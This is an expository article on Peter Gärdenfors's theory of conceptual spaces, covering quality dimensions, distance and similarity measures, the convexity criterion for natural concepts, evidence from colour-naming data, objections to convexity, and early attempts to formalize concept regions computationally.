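# Conceptual spaces as an interpretable representation for machine learning

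## What a conceptual space is

A conceptual space is a geometric model of how things resemble and differ from one another. Its axes are features that a person can name, such as hue, weight or sweetness. An object is a point in the space, and a concept such as "red" or "apple" is a region. The closer two points are, the more similar the objects they represent. Peter Gärdenfors, a philosopher and cognitive scientist at Lund University in Sweden, has developed the theory since the late 1980s, both to explain how people and animals form concepts and to give the builders of robots and other artificial systems a better way to store knowledge in them.

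Machine learning researchers also have reason to be interested in conceptual spaces, because every number in them stands for a named quality. A modern neural network turns each input, such as a photograph or a word, into a long list of numbers, and usually nobody can say what any one of them stands for. If a system instead sorted fruit by roundness and sweetness, a person who disagreed with a decision could look up the fruit's values and dispute a specific one.

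### Three levels of representation

When Gärdenfors began working on conceptual spaces, cognitive science had two main ways of modelling what a mind or a machine knows. In the symbolic approach, knowledge consists of sentences in a formal language, and thinking consists of applying rules to them. The rules depend only on the form of the symbols, so a program can deduce that Fido is an animal from "all dogs are animals" and "Fido is a dog" without any information about what a dog looks like. In the connectionist approach, an artificial neural network stores knowledge in the strengths of the connections among its many simple units, and it learns by adjusting those strengths.

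*Conceptual Spaces for Cognitive Architectures* (Lieto, Chella and Frixione, 2017) notes that a finite stock of basic symbols can be combined into a potentially infinite number of complex ones, whose meanings follow from the meanings of their parts. This makes symbols well suited to long chains of reasoning. The difficulty is explaining where new basic symbols come from, a problem Gärdenfors raises in *Symbolic, Conceptual and Subconceptual Representations*. A program can combine RIPE and MANGO once a programmer has supplied both, but if nobody has supplied RIPE, the program can't derive it from examples of ripe and hard mangoes. Symbols also don't represent degrees of similarity. ORANGE, RED and TUESDAY are just different tokens, and nothing in the notation puts orange closer to red than to Tuesday.

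Lieto and colleagues observe that neural networks take in raw images and sounds, so it is less puzzling how their representations connect to the world. But a network can learn to sort its inputs correctly without its makers being able to describe what it represents. Gärdenfors regards this as a basic problem with networks as a form of representation, and it largely remains one. In the 1990s he also complained that networks learn similarities slowly and only after excessive training. That criticism is now outdated, since a large pretrained model can often learn a new category from a handful of examples.

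Gärdenfors proposed a conceptual level between symbols and neural networks. In *Conceptual Spaces as a Framework for Knowledge Representation*, Gärdenfors (2004) argues that for many purposes symbols are too coarse and networks too fine-grained. He treats the three levels as descriptions of one system at different resolutions, so a researcher need not choose among them. When someone looks at a strawberry, the finest description is a pattern of activity across a great many receptor cells and neurons. At the conceptual level, the color is a point with a certain hue, saturation and brightness. At the symbolic level, it is the word "red". Going from neurons to the point reduces a huge number of dimensions to a few, and going from the point to the word means naming the region that contains the point.

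Scientists know a fair amount about how the reduction happens for colour. *Spaces in the Brain* (Balkenius and Gärdenfors, 2016) describes how each of the three kinds of cone in the human retina responds to a mixture of light intensity and wavelength, so the brain can separate brightness from hue only by combining their responses. The possible cone responses form a cube, but the colours people experience form a double cone, with a circle of hues around its middle that has no counterpart in the receptors. Balkenius and Gärdenfors acknowledge that for most other psychological spaces, the neural representation is unknown.

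The conceptual level relies mainly on distance. A child who already perceives hue, saturation and brightness needs few examples to learn "red", because each example also gives information about nearby shades. Once the word names a region, its meaning does not consist of other words. Gärdenfors therefore claims that conceptual spaces solve the symbol grounding problem, the problem of how symbols in a formal system can get their meaning from anything other than more symbols. That claim is too strong, at least for machines, because the region gives "red" its meaning only if something has already placed objects at the right points, and a robot needs sensors and a good deal of processing to do that.

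### Where the theory came from

Gärdenfors came to geometry through a problem about induction, the inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. In *Induction, Conceptual Spaces and AI* (1990), he asked how a computer could tell which predicates are suitable for such inferences. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, Nelson Goodman defines a thing as "grue" if someone examines it before some future date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. Yet "all emeralds are grue" predicts that emeralds not examined before that date will be blue, and logic alone gives no reason to prefer "green".

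The 1990 paper attributes the difficulty to starting from a fixed language whose predicates all have equal standing. An AI system that stores its knowledge as sentences has the same difficulty. In a space with dimensions for colour and time, "green" occupies one compact patch of colour at every date, while "grue" switches from the green patch to the blue one at an arbitrary moment. Gärdenfors proposed that natural properties, the ones suited to induction, are convex regions of such a space.

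One objection is that the shape of a region depends on the axes, so in a space with grue-like axes, "green" would be the irregular region. Gärdenfors has a decent reply for humans. He holds that the sensory dimensions are largely innate and that natural selection favoured animals whose dimensions matched the world well enough for them to find food and avoid danger. He draws on the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who argued that a creature to which all stimuli were equally alike could never acquire a habit, so some spacing of qualities must come before learning. An artificial system gets its axes from a designer or from training data, so the reply applies to it only to the extent that this source provides axes that match the world.

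The idea of a space of qualities predates 1990. *Category-based induction in conceptual spaces* (Osta-Vélez and Gärdenfors, 2020) lists Quine's "quality spaces", Rudolf Carnap's "attribute spaces" and Robert Stalnaker's "logical spaces" among its forerunners in philosophy. Psychology contributed the work of Roger Shepard, whose 1987 law of generalization relates distance in such a space to behaviour. Gärdenfors set out the full theory in his book *Conceptual Spaces* (2000), which covers dimensions, concepts, semantics, induction and computation. His second book, *The Geometry of Meaning* (2014), extends the analysis of word meaning to the main word classes, including verbs and prepositions.

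### Dimensions, domains, properties and concepts

A quality dimension is one respect in which a person, an animal or a machine can compare things. Each dimension has its own structure. Weight is a half-line that starts at zero. Hue is a circle, since red shades through orange, yellow, green, blue and purple back into red. Some are dimensions only in a loose sense. Biological species, for example, form a branching tree. Gärdenfors still measures distance on it, using the length of the path between two species, and by this measure whales are closer to rats than to fish.

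People learn some dimensions rather than getting them from the senses. In the psychologist Jean Piaget's experiments, small children confused the volume of a liquid with its height in the glass. Gärdenfors takes this to show that they have yet to acquire volume as a separate dimension, which happens at about age five. Science adds more dimensions. Newton's distinction between mass and weight has hardly any counterpart in perception, but physics students learn to use it. Instruments measure scientific dimensions, such as grams of sugar per fruit, while phenomenal dimensions, such as sweetness, describe how things seem to a perceiver. Designers usually describe a robot's inputs in scientific terms, but the people who want explanations from it mostly think in phenomenal ones.

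Dimensions are grouped into domains. Two dimensions are integral if an object cannot have a value on one without having a value on the other; a tone with a pitch must also have a loudness. Otherwise they are separable. A domain is a set of dimensions that are integral with each other and separable from all others. The standard example is colour, whose dimensions are hue, which forms a circle, saturation, which runs from grey to full intensity, and brightness, which runs from black to white.

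Taken literally, this test for integral dimensions is too easy to pass. Every parallelogram that has a height also has a tilt, yet experiments have found height and tilt to be separable. In practice, psychologists go by whether people take in a difference as a single whole, as with the saturation and brightness of a colour patch, or attend to each dimension separately. This distinction is a matter of degree. Johannesson (2001), in *The Problem of Combining Integral and Separable Dimensions*, points out that the literature contains few truly integral pairs and that many fall somewhere in between. Writers on conceptual spaces therefore use "domain" rather loosely, for any group of dimensions that belong together.

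A property is a region in one domain, as "red" is in colour space and "sweet" is in taste space. A concept usually spans several domains. For "apple", Osta-Vélez and Gärdenfors list a region in each of colour, shape, taste, texture, nutrition and smell, and they add the correlations between these regions. In apples, sweetness correlates strongly with sugar content and more weakly with redness. Without these correlations, the concept would give no more reason to expect a red apple to be sweet than a green one. Each dimension or domain also has a salience weight, a number for how much it counts when someone compares two things.

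### Distance and similarity

Two formulas cover most of what the literature does with distance. Write $x_i$ and $y_i$ for the positions of two objects on dimension $i$, and $w_i$ for the salience weight of that dimension. The weighted Euclidean distance is

$$d_E(x,y)=\sqrt{\sum_i w_i\,(x_i-y_i)^2}$$

and the weighted city-block distance, which takes its name from walking along a grid of streets, is

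$$d_C(x,y)=\sum_i w_i\,|x_i-y_i|.$$

If two objects differ by 3 on one dimension and by 4 on another, and both weights are 1, the Euclidean distance is 5 and the city-block distance is 7. Psychologists have found that the Euclidean formula normally fits people's judgements about integral dimensions and that the city-block formula mostly fits their judgements about separable ones. This makes sense if people add up separable differences one at a time and perceive an integral difference as a single gap. (Hue needs one extra step, because it is an angle. Hues of 350 and 10 degrees are 20 degrees apart, so a program has to convert hue and saturation into a position on a disc before it applies the Euclidean formula.)

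Most real objects vary on both kinds of dimension at once. Johannesson tested this case in a pilot with twelve participants, using 81 parallelograms that differed in height, tilt, saturation and brightness. He compared people's ratings of how different two figures looked with the predictions of various formulas. Adding a distance for shape to a distance for colour generally predicted the ratings better than any single formula over all four dimensions. A single formula did best only for figures so alike that people confused them. The overall result fits the theory well, since it amounts to using Euclidean distance within a domain and adding the distances across domains.

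Similarity then falls off with distance:

$$s(x,y)=e^{-c\,d(x,y)}$$

Here $c$ is a positive number that sets how fast similarity falls with distance. Identical objects have similarity 1, and each further unit of distance multiplies the similarity by the same factor. With $c=0.5$, similarity is 0.61 at distance 1, 0.37 at distance 2 and 0.22 at distance 3.

The exponential comes from Shepard (1987), *Toward a Universal Law of Generalization for Psychological Science*, which found that the probability of carrying a response over from one stimulus to another decays roughly exponentially with the distance between them. *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization* (Shepard and Kannappan, 1990) restates Shepard's argument for why it should. An animal that falls ill after eating a berry assumes that the berry lies in some "consequential" region of the space, but does not know the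 region's location, size or shape. The closer a second berry lies to the first, the more of the possible regions contain both. Averaging over these regions gives a curve close to an exponential.

Psychologists can test this law without circularity, even though they derive the distances from similarity judgements, because Shepard's method for placing stimuli in a space assumes only that similarity decreases with distance and leaves the form of the decrease open (*Universal Law Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli*, 2023). The published version of that paper, *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* (Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues, 2024), found strong support for the law in more than 600,000 human judgements about natural images. It tested a broad form of the law, which requires a curve that is steep at first and then flattens, and is less specific than an exponential.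 The exponential is a sensible default, but it does not fit all the data. Nosofsky (1988) reported identification and categorization experiments in which similarity followed a Gaussian curve, $e^{-c\,d^2}$, which stays nearly flat for very small distances before it drops.

Changing the salience weights lets the same space represent different similarity judgments in different contexts. Osta-Vélez and Gärdenfors mention that people generally find apples more like tomatoes than like dates, but that this should change when they are choosing a dessert. In an invented example, the apple has a roundness of 9 and a sweetness of 6, the tomato 9 and 2, and the date 3 and 8. With both weights at 1, the city-block distance from apple to tomato is 4 and from apple to date 8. If the weight of sweetness rises to 1.6 and that of roundness falls to 0.4, the distance to the tomato becomes 6.4 and the distance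 to the date 5.6, so the apple is now more like the date.

Letting the weights vary with context answers an old criticism of geometric models, that they cannot handle context. But someone who can choose new weights for every context can fit a great many judgements after the fact. An explanation such as "it was closest to the apples" is therefore incomplete unless it also gives the weights and, ideally, a reason for them.

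### Named axes and word embeddings

A word embedding is also a space with points and distances. A program reads a large body of text and assigns each word a list of numbers, often several hundred, so that words from similar contexts get similar lists. "Apple" ends up near "pear", as it would in a conceptual space. But nobody can say what the 117th number means. For a typical embedding, this is because training depends only on the lengths of the lists, treated as vectors, and the angles between them. Rotating the entire space would change every word's coordinates, but the embedding would work exactly as before, so no set of axes is the right one. Gärdenfors had pointed out that it may be possible to describe what a neural network has learned as a space with dimensions, but that there is no general recipe for finding out what the dimensions mean. Some directions in an embedding may still follow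 a nameable feature, such as size, but a researcher has to look for them.

The axes of a conceptual space are named from the outset, but the evidence for those names is stronger for some dimensions than for others. Rotating the axes changes city-block distances, so people's similarity judgements about separable dimensions contain evidence about where the axes lie. Rotation does not change Euclidean distances with equal weights, so judgements about colour could fit the Euclidean formula perfectly without showing that people compare colours by saturation and brightness rather than by some mixture of the two. Jones and Goldstone, in *The Structure of Integral Dimensions*, raise a related concern that the ordinary coordinate system assumes orthogonal axes, which may have no psychological meaning for integral dimensions. If they are right, "this one is less saturated" is easy to understand but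 may not describe how anyone perceived the colour.

### Interpretable, explained and faithful

A representation is interpretable if a person can tell what the coordinates of a point mean. This is a property of the space, and it doesn't depend on any decision the system makes. An explanation gives the reasons for one decision, for example that a fruit went into the apple bin because its shape and taste put it nearer to a typical apple than to a typical pear. An explanation is faithful if it describes what determined the output, and it can be readable without being faithful.

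Suppose a packing plant uses an ordinary neural network to sort fruit from photographs. The apples in the training photographs happened to be in green crates, so the network's output depends on the crate. The plant then adds a second program, which places each fruit in a conceptual space and prints a sentence about its roundness to explain the sorting. The space is interpretable, but the explanation is false. Repainting the crates would change the sorting without changing the sentences.

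The plant could do better by making the decision in the space itself, for instance by assigning each fruit to the nearest typical fruit. The coordinates in the sentence would then be the ones that determined the decision, and anyone could check this by changing a coordinate and watching the output. But if a neural network estimates the coordinates from the photograph, the "sweetness" value may itself depend on the colour of the crate. The sentence would then describe the last step of the computation faithfully but mislead readers about the earlier steps.

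## Concepts as convex regions

A region is convex if it contains every point between any two of its points. A disc is convex, but a crescent is not, because the straight line from one tip to the other runs outside it. In his 2000 book, Gärdenfors made convexity a requirement for natural properties. *On convexity and efficiency in semantic systems* (Imel and Zaslavsky, 2026) quotes this requirement, known as Criterion P, as "a natural property is a convex region of a domain in a conceptual space". Gärdenfors also holds that most properties with simple names are natural, so the criterion predicts that no language should have a simple word for "red or blue" unless the word also covers purple, which lies between them on the hue circle.

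In symbols, a region $C$ is convex if, for all points $x$ and $y$ in $C$ and every number $\alpha$ from 0 to 1,

$$\alpha x+(1-\alpha)\,y\in C.$$

Setting $\alpha$ to ½ gives the midpoint, and the other values give the rest of the line segment. The formula requires straight lines, and some dimensions don't have them. On the hue circle, "between" means along the shorter arc, and on the tree of species it means on the path from one species to another.

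Criterion P applies only to properties. For concepts such as "apple", Gärdenfors proposes Criterion C, which requires the regions that make up the concept to be convex as well.

### Learning and agreeing on meanings

Gärdenfors's main argument for convexity is that it lets people learn a concept from a few examples. Suppose a child hears adults call a pale leaf and a dark leaf "green". If the child's concepts are convex, the child can infer that every shade on the line between those two is also green. A third green example off that line extends the inference to a whole triangle. In general, if a set of examples belongs to a convex concept, so does every point in its convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains them all. Balkenius and Gärdenfors describe similar generalization in movement. Someone who has learned to reach three points on a plane can, under ideal conditions, work out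 how to reach any other point on it.

Learning a concept from few examples depends on the space having few dimensions. Four examples are enough to enclose a volume in three-dimensional colour space, but a 300-dimensional embedding requires 301. Even with that many, a new item will almost always fall outside the examples' convex hull if the items vary in all 300 dimensions. A child also can't learn where green ends by interpolating between examples, because the boundary lies somewhere beyond them.

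Some experimental evidence links convexity to learning. In *ease of learning explains semantic universals*, Jakub Szymanik describes work with Shane Steinert-Threlkeld in which simple neural networks learned the words of artificial colour-naming systems. The two researchers argue that ease of learning explains why colour words across languages denote convex regions.

Another argument, from Gärdenfors's *Natural Concepts and the Economics of Cognition and Communication*, is that convexity and some further criteria make it possible for people to mean the same thing by a word. Gärdenfors and Massimo Warglien had earlier modelled conversation as a "meeting of minds", in which speakers adjust their interpretations to each other until they reach a fixed point, where further adjustment changes nothing. L. E. J. Brouwer proved that a continuous function from a closed, bounded, convex region into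 itself leaves at least one point where it is. So if a round of adjustments works like such a function, there is a meaning the speakers can settle on.

This support is weaker than it may seem. The theorem shows that a shared meaning exists but not that speakers will find it. It also holds for any region that can be moulded into a ball without tearing, such as a five-pointed star, so it doesn't single out convex regions.

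### Classifying by the nearest prototype

The remaining argument starts from prototypes, the most typical points of concepts. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a chicken, and a conceptual space can represent this by placing the robin nearer to the bird prototype. Someone who stores only the prototypes can classify a new object by finding the nearest prototype. This rule divides the space into a Voronoi tessellation, with one cell for each prototype.

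With Euclidean distance, every cell is convex. Let $p$ be the prototype of a cell and $q$ any other prototype. A point $x$ is at least as close to $p$ as to $q$ when

$$\|x-p\|^2\le\|x-q\|^2.$$

Multiplying out both sides gives $\|x\|^2$ on each, and once these cancel, what remains is

$$2\,(q-p)\cdot x\;\le\;\|q\|^2-\|p\|^2,$$

where the dot stands for multiplying matching coordinates and adding up the products. The left side is linear in $x$. If two points satisfy the inequality, the value for any point between them lies between their two values, so that point satisfies it too. The cell of $p$ contains exactly the points that satisfy the inequality for every rival $q$. When two points satisfy all of these inequalities, every point between them does as well, and the cell is convex.

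The proof still works if the dimensions have different salience weights. Multiplying each coordinate by the square root of its weight turns the weighted distance into the ordinary Euclidean distance, and this rescaling keeps straight lines straight.

An invented example has two dimensions, sweetness and sourness, each on a scale from 0 to 10. The prototypes are lemon at (2, 9), orange at (6, 5) and banana at (8, 1).

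| Item | Weights (sweetness, sourness) | To lemon | To orange | To banana | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 6) | 1, 1 | 4.24 | 1.41 | 5.83 | orange |
| (5, 9) | 1, 1 | 3.00 | 4.12 | 8.54 | lemon |
| (5, 9) | 2, ½ | 4.24 | 3.16 | 7.07 | orange |
| (0, 0) | 1, 1 | 9.22 | 7.81 | 8.06 | orange |

With equal weights, the boundary between lemon and orange is the line on which both distances are the same:

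$$(s-2)^2+(t-9)^2=(s-6)^2+(t-5)^2,$$

where $s$ is sweetness and $t$ is sourness. This simplifies to $t=s+3$. At a sweetness of 5, then, anything with a sourness above 8 is a lemon, which is why (5, 6) is an orange and (5, 9) is a lemon.

Multiplying squared sweetness differences by 2 and squared sourness differences by ½, while keeping the same prototypes, moves the boundary to $t=4s-9$. The old and new lines both pass through (4, 7), halfway between the prototypes, but the new one is much steeper. A fruit with a sweetness of 5 now needs a sourness above 11 to be a lemon, which is more than the scale allows, so the fruit at (5, 9) becomes an orange.

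In the last row, the rule classifies something with no taste, such as water, as an orange, because a Voronoi tessellation assigns every point to some prototype. A system that uses such a tessellation also needs a rule for rejecting objects that are too far from every prototype.

In *The evolution of convex categories*, Gerhard Jäger (2007) showed that convex categories can also result from the evolution of communication strategies, so the theory needn't assume them. Suppose a listener interprets each word as one particular point in the space, and both people do better the closer this point is to what the speaker has in mind. The speaker does best by choosing the word whose point is nearest to that meaning. With Euclidean distance, the words then divide the space into convex nearest-prototype cells.

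### Evidence from colour words

Colour is the best test case for Criterion P, because psychologists know much about the structure of colour space and linguists have naming data from many languages. The World Color Survey, which Paul Kay and co-workers launched in 1976, covers 110 unwritten languages with around 25 speakers each. Every speaker saw 330 colour chips one at a time, in random order, and named each with a basic colour term from their own language. The chips comprise 40 hues at eight levels of lightness, plus ten steps from white to black.

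Jäger (2010), in *Natural Color Categories Are Convex Sets*, concluded that these data support Gärdenfors's hypothesis for all the languages of the world. The slides of a talk on the analysis, *The semantics of color terms* (Jäger, 2010), give the procedure and the numbers. Individual speakers' answers were extremely noisy, so Jäger first cleaned them using principal component analysis, a technique for finding a few underlying patterns that account for most of the variation in the data. He applied it to a table with a row for each colour term and a column for each chip, and fifteen patterns explained 91.6 percent of the variation. He then reconstructed each speaker's categories from these patterns alone and assigned every chip to the category in which it had the highest degree of membership.

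Jäger used the chips' positions in colour space only at this stage. He placed them in L\*a\*b\* space, whose axes run from black to white, red to green and blue to yellow, and whose distances roughly match perceived differences. For every pair of terms in a speaker's system, a program searched for the flat boundary that best separated their chips. A term's region consists of the points on its side of all its boundaries, so it is convex by construction. On average, these regions classified 93.7 percent of the chips correctly.

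This is good evidence that colour categories are close to convex. The cleaning did not use the chips' positions, so it could not have simply built in convexity, but it may have removed some real irregularities along with the noise. The paper's wording is less careful than Jäger's in the abstract of another talk, *Colors, features and power laws*, where he writes that colour terms form convex regions "with a good approximation".

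Imel and Zaslavsky analysed the same survey and found a different weakness. They scored each category by dividing the number of chips in it by the number in its convex hull, so a perfectly convex category scores 1. Real colour systems scored high, but so did 39 altered versions of each system, which they made by shifting all its categories around the hue circle, so that a word for red might cover shades of orange and yellow. Only 13 percent of the real systems were more convex than all of their shifted versions.

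One probable reason is that most of the chips lie on the surface of the colour solid, the irregular three-dimensional body formed by all visible colours. On a perfectly round surface, no point lies on a straight line between two others, so any category would score 1, whatever its shape. Jäger's method is a stricter test because it requires flat boundaries between categories. Neither test provides much evidence about the duller colours inside the solid.

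Efficiency did distinguish real systems from shifted ones. It measures how well a set of words trades off the amount of information it requires against how accurately a listener can recover the colour a speaker had in mind. Of the real systems, 93 percent were more efficient than all of their shifted versions. Imel and Zaslavsky also fitted a statistical model to tell real systems from shifted ones using both convexity and efficiency. Its log-likelihood, a measure of fit that is better the closer it is to zero, was −287.5. This fell to −309.0 without convexity and to −4010.2 without efficiency.

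Imel and Zaslavsky then generated 971,525 perfectly convex colour systems by choosing prototypes that would make communication inaccurate, and many of these systems were highly inefficient. For colour, however, the most efficient systems possible are mostly convex. They conclude that languages are under pressure to be efficient and that convexity is largely a by-product. If they are right, convexity explains much less about why languages have the colour words they do. But it still describes those words well, and someone building a colour classifier can use that description without settling what caused the convexity.

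Much less evidence exists outside colour. Imel and Zaslavsky mention an experiment in which the philosopher Igor Douven placed artificial pictures of containers in a space where distances match similarity. The pictures people considered typical of a category formed mostly convex regions. Imel and Zaslavsky also mention a likely counterexample from kinship. Northern Paiute, a language of the western United States, has terms that grandparents and grandchildren use for each other, so a single word covers two generations but not the several in between.

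### The case against convexity

Hernández-Conde (2017) argues in *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces* that none of the usual arguments establishes convexity as a requirement. He points out that the benefits of prototypes don't depend on it. A system that stores only prototypes saves memory whatever shape its regions have, and typicality makes sense as long as a region contains every point between its prototype and any of its members. Such a region is called star-shaped, and Bechberger and Kühnberger (2018) use a version of these regions instead of convex ones in *Formalized Conceptual Spaces with a Geometric Representation of Correlations*. Hernández-Conde also considers Jäger's evolutionary argument circular as support for convexity, because it assumes Euclidean distance, which guarantees convex cells.

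Much therefore depends on the distance formula. Both standard formulas belong to the Minkowski family,

$$d_p(x,y)=\Big(\sum_i |x_i-y_i|^p\Big)^{1/p},$$

which gives city-block distance for $p=1$ and Euclidean distance for $p=2$. Hernández-Conde shows that for other values than 2, nearest-prototype regions can fail to be convex. The fruit example does so with city-block distance. The item (6, 2.5) is 2.5 from the orange and 3.5 from the banana, and the item (10, 4.5) is 4.5 from the orange and 5.5 from the banana, so both are oranges. The point halfway between them, (8, 3.5), is 3.5 from the orange but only 2.5 from the banana. A banana thus lies exactly between two oranges.

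Gärdenfors could answer that Criterion P concerns single domains, whose dimensions are integral, and that Euclidean distance suits integral dimensions. Hernández-Conde responds that this would be circular, because researchers decide whether dimensions are integral partly by whether Euclidean distance fits them. Hernández-Conde adds that the fit isn't perfect, since the best value of $p$ for integral dimensions was 1.7 in a 1972 experiment by the psychologists Handel and Imai.

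The circularity objection is fair, although Gärdenfors replies that the fit is only one of several criteria for integral dimensions. The value of 1.7 matters less in practice than Hernández-Conde suggests. Between sweetness 7 and sweetness 10, the orange–banana boundary deviates from a straight line by at most about 0.15 points for $p=1.7$, compared with about 0.67 points for city-block distance. On a ten-point scale, people's judgements are probably too noisy to reveal the smaller deviation.

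Hernández-Conde also describes how regions can lose their convexity even with Euclidean distance. He imagines someone who has seen hundreds of dogs but very few foxes, and who therefore classifies an unfamiliar fox as a dog. To model this, he multiplies the distance to each prototype by a weight such as $1+1/n$, where $n$ is the number of known examples of the concept. These weights apply to whole concepts, unlike salience weights, which apply to dimensions. Suppose that dogs average 2 on some scale, with a weight close to 1, and that the only known fox is at 6, with a weight of 2. Animals between about 4.7 and 10 then count as foxes, and those on either side of that range count as dogs.

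The dog region now has a gap in the middle, so it isn't convex. But the rule also classifies an animal at 11 as a dog because it is beyond the fox on the side away from the dogs, and few people would agree. Gärdenfors replies in *Convexity is a testable prediction in the theory of conceptual spaces* that he knows of no psychological data supporting this way of categorizing.

Gärdenfors's overall reply is that Hernández-Conde has mistaken an empirical hypothesis for a condition that every application must meet. Most of the objections show only that convexity could fail in some domain, which is true of any hypothesis with empirical content. He also denies that convexity depends on nearest-prototype classification. Length and weight have no prototypes, yet "long" and "heavy" still cover convex stretches of their dimensions. Treating convexity as a hypothesis answers the charge that it is an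 arbitrary requirement, but it also means that convexity needs testing in each new domain, since the colour results don't establish that "creditworthy" or "malignant" is a convex region.

One of Hernández-Conde's objections is that the outline of an apple is not convex, because it has a dent at the stem. Gärdenfors answers that this confuses physical space with the shape domain, where each whole outline is one point. The hypothesis is that any shape between two apple shapes in that domain is also an apple shape. The distinction is correct, but Gärdenfors concedes that nobody can test the hypothesis directly until someone specifies the structure of the shape domain.

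Swans are a harder case, since they are black or white and never grey. Gärdenfors replies that colour doesn't help to determine whether something is a swan. European explorers accepted the black birds they found in Australia as swans, and people would presumably accept a yellow one that was like a swan in every other respect. This is a good answer for swans, but the same move could protect the theory from almost any counterexample. Whenever a concept has a gap on some dimension, a defender can declare the dimension irrelevant. To keep the hypothesis testable, one would have to decide which dimensions matter before looking for gaps. (Apples don't need the same defence. Hernández-Conde argues that red and green apples leave a gap at orange, but there are yellow apples and plenty of orange-red ones.)

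Even if every property is convex, a concept that combines them may not be. Hernández-Conde discusses "mountain", which depends on both height and width. A very high formation counts as a mountain at almost any width, but a low, wide one may not. Gärdenfors expects the resulting region to be a triangle, which is convex. But nobody has given a reason why the boundary should not curve inwards, and if it does, some points between two mountains will not be mountains.

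### Being far from average

Convexity also depends on the choice of dimensions. Let $x$ be a person's height, measured in standard deviations above or below the average, and let "far from average" mean that $x$ is greater than 2 or less than −2. The values −3 and 3 both qualify, but 0, which lies between them, doesn't, so the concept isn't convex. If we use the dimension $u=x^2$ instead, "far from average" becomes $u>4$. This is a single interval, so the concept is now convex, although it covers the same people.

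A designer can make any concept convex by defining a dimension that has the value 1 for members of the concept and 0 for everything else. On this dimension the concept is a single point, which is trivially convex. Criterion P therefore excludes no concepts unless something other than the concept determines the dimensions. Gärdenfors's answer to "grue" needed the same restriction. This restriction matters particularly for machine learning because a neural network that learns its own dimensions can make many classes convex.

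People's similarity judgements can supply the restriction. A very short person at −3 and a very tall person at 3 are 6 apart on $x$ but have the same position on $u$. If people perceived height as $u$, they would judge these two exactly alike in height, which they don't. So $x$ is the better dimension for perceived height, and "far from average" is non-convex on it. This is consistent with Criterion P, which concerns properties with simple names. English has simple words for the two convex halves, "tall" and "short", but uses a phrase for their combination.

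The Northern Paiute kinship terms are a harder problem because they are words with this structure. On a scale of generations where parents are at 1 and children at −1, grandparents are at 2 and grandchildren at −2. Squaring the number puts both at 4 and makes the concept that covers them convex. But this fix is ad hoc unless speakers also treat the two relationships as alike in other ways, such as in the duties they involve.

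Sometimes there is already evidence for the other dimension. To show that an optimally efficient system can be non-convex, Imel and Zaslavsky use a circle of walking directions with two categories, "straight" (forward or backward) and "turn" (left or right). Each category consists of two opposite parts of the circle, so neither is convex. But their model measures the similarity of two directions $a$ and $b$ as $|\cos(a-b)|$, which makes opposite directions identical. In a space built from these similarities, forward and backward would be the same point. Doubling every angle produces such a space, and both categories are convex in it. The proof is sound for the circle they chose, but it is a weak counterexample to Criterion P because that criterion is about regions in a similarity space.

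### Which convex regions are natural

Even with the dimensions fixed, convexity allows far too many concepts. In the fruit space, items with a sourness between 4.9 and 5.1 form a convex strip, but nobody needs a word for it. Gärdenfors never claimed that convexity was enough, and he and others have since tried to specify what else a natural concept requires.

Douven and Gärdenfors argue in *What Are Natural Concepts?* (2020) that natural concepts are the cells of an optimally designed similarity space. An engineer dividing the fruit space for a creature with limited memory could use a single category, which would be easy to store but would convey nothing about an item. A separate category for every point would convey everything but exceed the creature's memory. A good design lies between these extremes and must also be easy to learn and use. The narrow strip would be a poor choice because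 its members range from not sweet at all to extremely sweet, so no prototype could represent them well.

On this approach, convexity can follow from good design instead of being a separate assumption. Imel and Zaslavsky credit Douven and Gärdenfors with showing that colour space divides into convex regions when the division is well formed, meaning roughly that members of the same category are alike and members of different categories are not. The account is harder to apply when people's needs differ, because the best division of a space depends partly on who will use it and for what. Languages spoken in cold regions, for example, are less likely to use one word for both ice and snow. The designer of a classifier has to choose which users and purposes to serve, and a division that is optimal for shoppers may not suit a fruit importer.

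In *Natural concepts in conceptual spaces*, Corina Strößner accepts Jäger's evolutionary argument that properties within one domain, such as colours, are convex. She points out that the argument doesn't easily extend to most nouns, which span several domains, so she looks for separate criteria for them. Convexity alone is too weak a criterion for nouns. "Blue, cube-shaped and bitter" combines convex regions from three domains into another convex region, but hardly anything fits it and it supports no predictions. It lacks the correlations that make "apple" useful. A criterion for nouns has to take account of such correlations, which depend on what the world contains as well as on the geometry of the space.

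A concept can also be natural for a mind without matching any real division in the world. Scholz and Vosgerau (2025), in *Conceptual spaces: Naturalness or cognitive sparseness?*, examine whether proponents of the theory are justified in treating naturalness for a mind as naturalness in general. The paper is part of Sebastian Scholz's Düsseldorf dissertation, *Conceptual Spaces Between Mind and World* (2025), which distinguishes cognitive sparseness from objectivity. Roughly, a concept is cognitively sparse if it is one of the few that a mind with limited resources would pick out from the countless regions available, and objective if it corresponds to how things are, regardless of convenience.

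A concept can be convex and cognitively economical without being objective. In a space with dimensions for body shape and habitat, whales lie among the fish, and a concept that includes both is compact and easy to learn. But whales breathe air and suckle their young, so someone who relied on this concept would get much of their biology wrong. Applying the criteria of convexity and cognitive economy would not correct the mistake, because the concept meets both. Scholz argues that we reach objective concepts through scientific practice, and biologists found the dimensions that group whales with mammals.

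## Turning regions into computable models

Implementing Gärdenfors's theory in a program requires several choices that the theory leaves open. A region contains infinitely many points, so the program needs a compact format for storing it. It also needs a rule for borderline cases, because there is no sharp line between red and orange, and procedures for operations on concepts, such as combining "green" and "banana" into "green banana". The correlations between a concept's domains are the hardest to handle, and Bechberger and Kühnberger point out that Gärdenfors proposes no concrete way to represent them.

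### Earlier formalizations

Janet Aisbett and Greg Gibbon published an early formalization in 2001. They treated concepts as convex regions of the whole space and defined distance and similarity for both points and regions. Bechberger and Kühnberger consider their formalization very thorough but too abstract to implement.

In 2009, Adams and Raubal proposed storing a concept as one convex polytope per domain, which a computer can handle efficiently. A polytope is a region with flat faces, so a program can store it as a list of linear inequalities. Polytopes can follow the outline of a region quite closely. But each covers a single domain, so "apple" has a region of colours and a separate region of tastes, and the stored data doesn't connect redness with sweetness.

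John Rickard and co-workers stored connections between properties in a table of how often they occur together. An entry of 0.8 for "sour" and "green" under "apple" means that 80 percent of the sour apples were also green. But someone must first divide each domain into named properties, and the table can't capture any correlation finer than that division.

### Why boxes cannot express correlations

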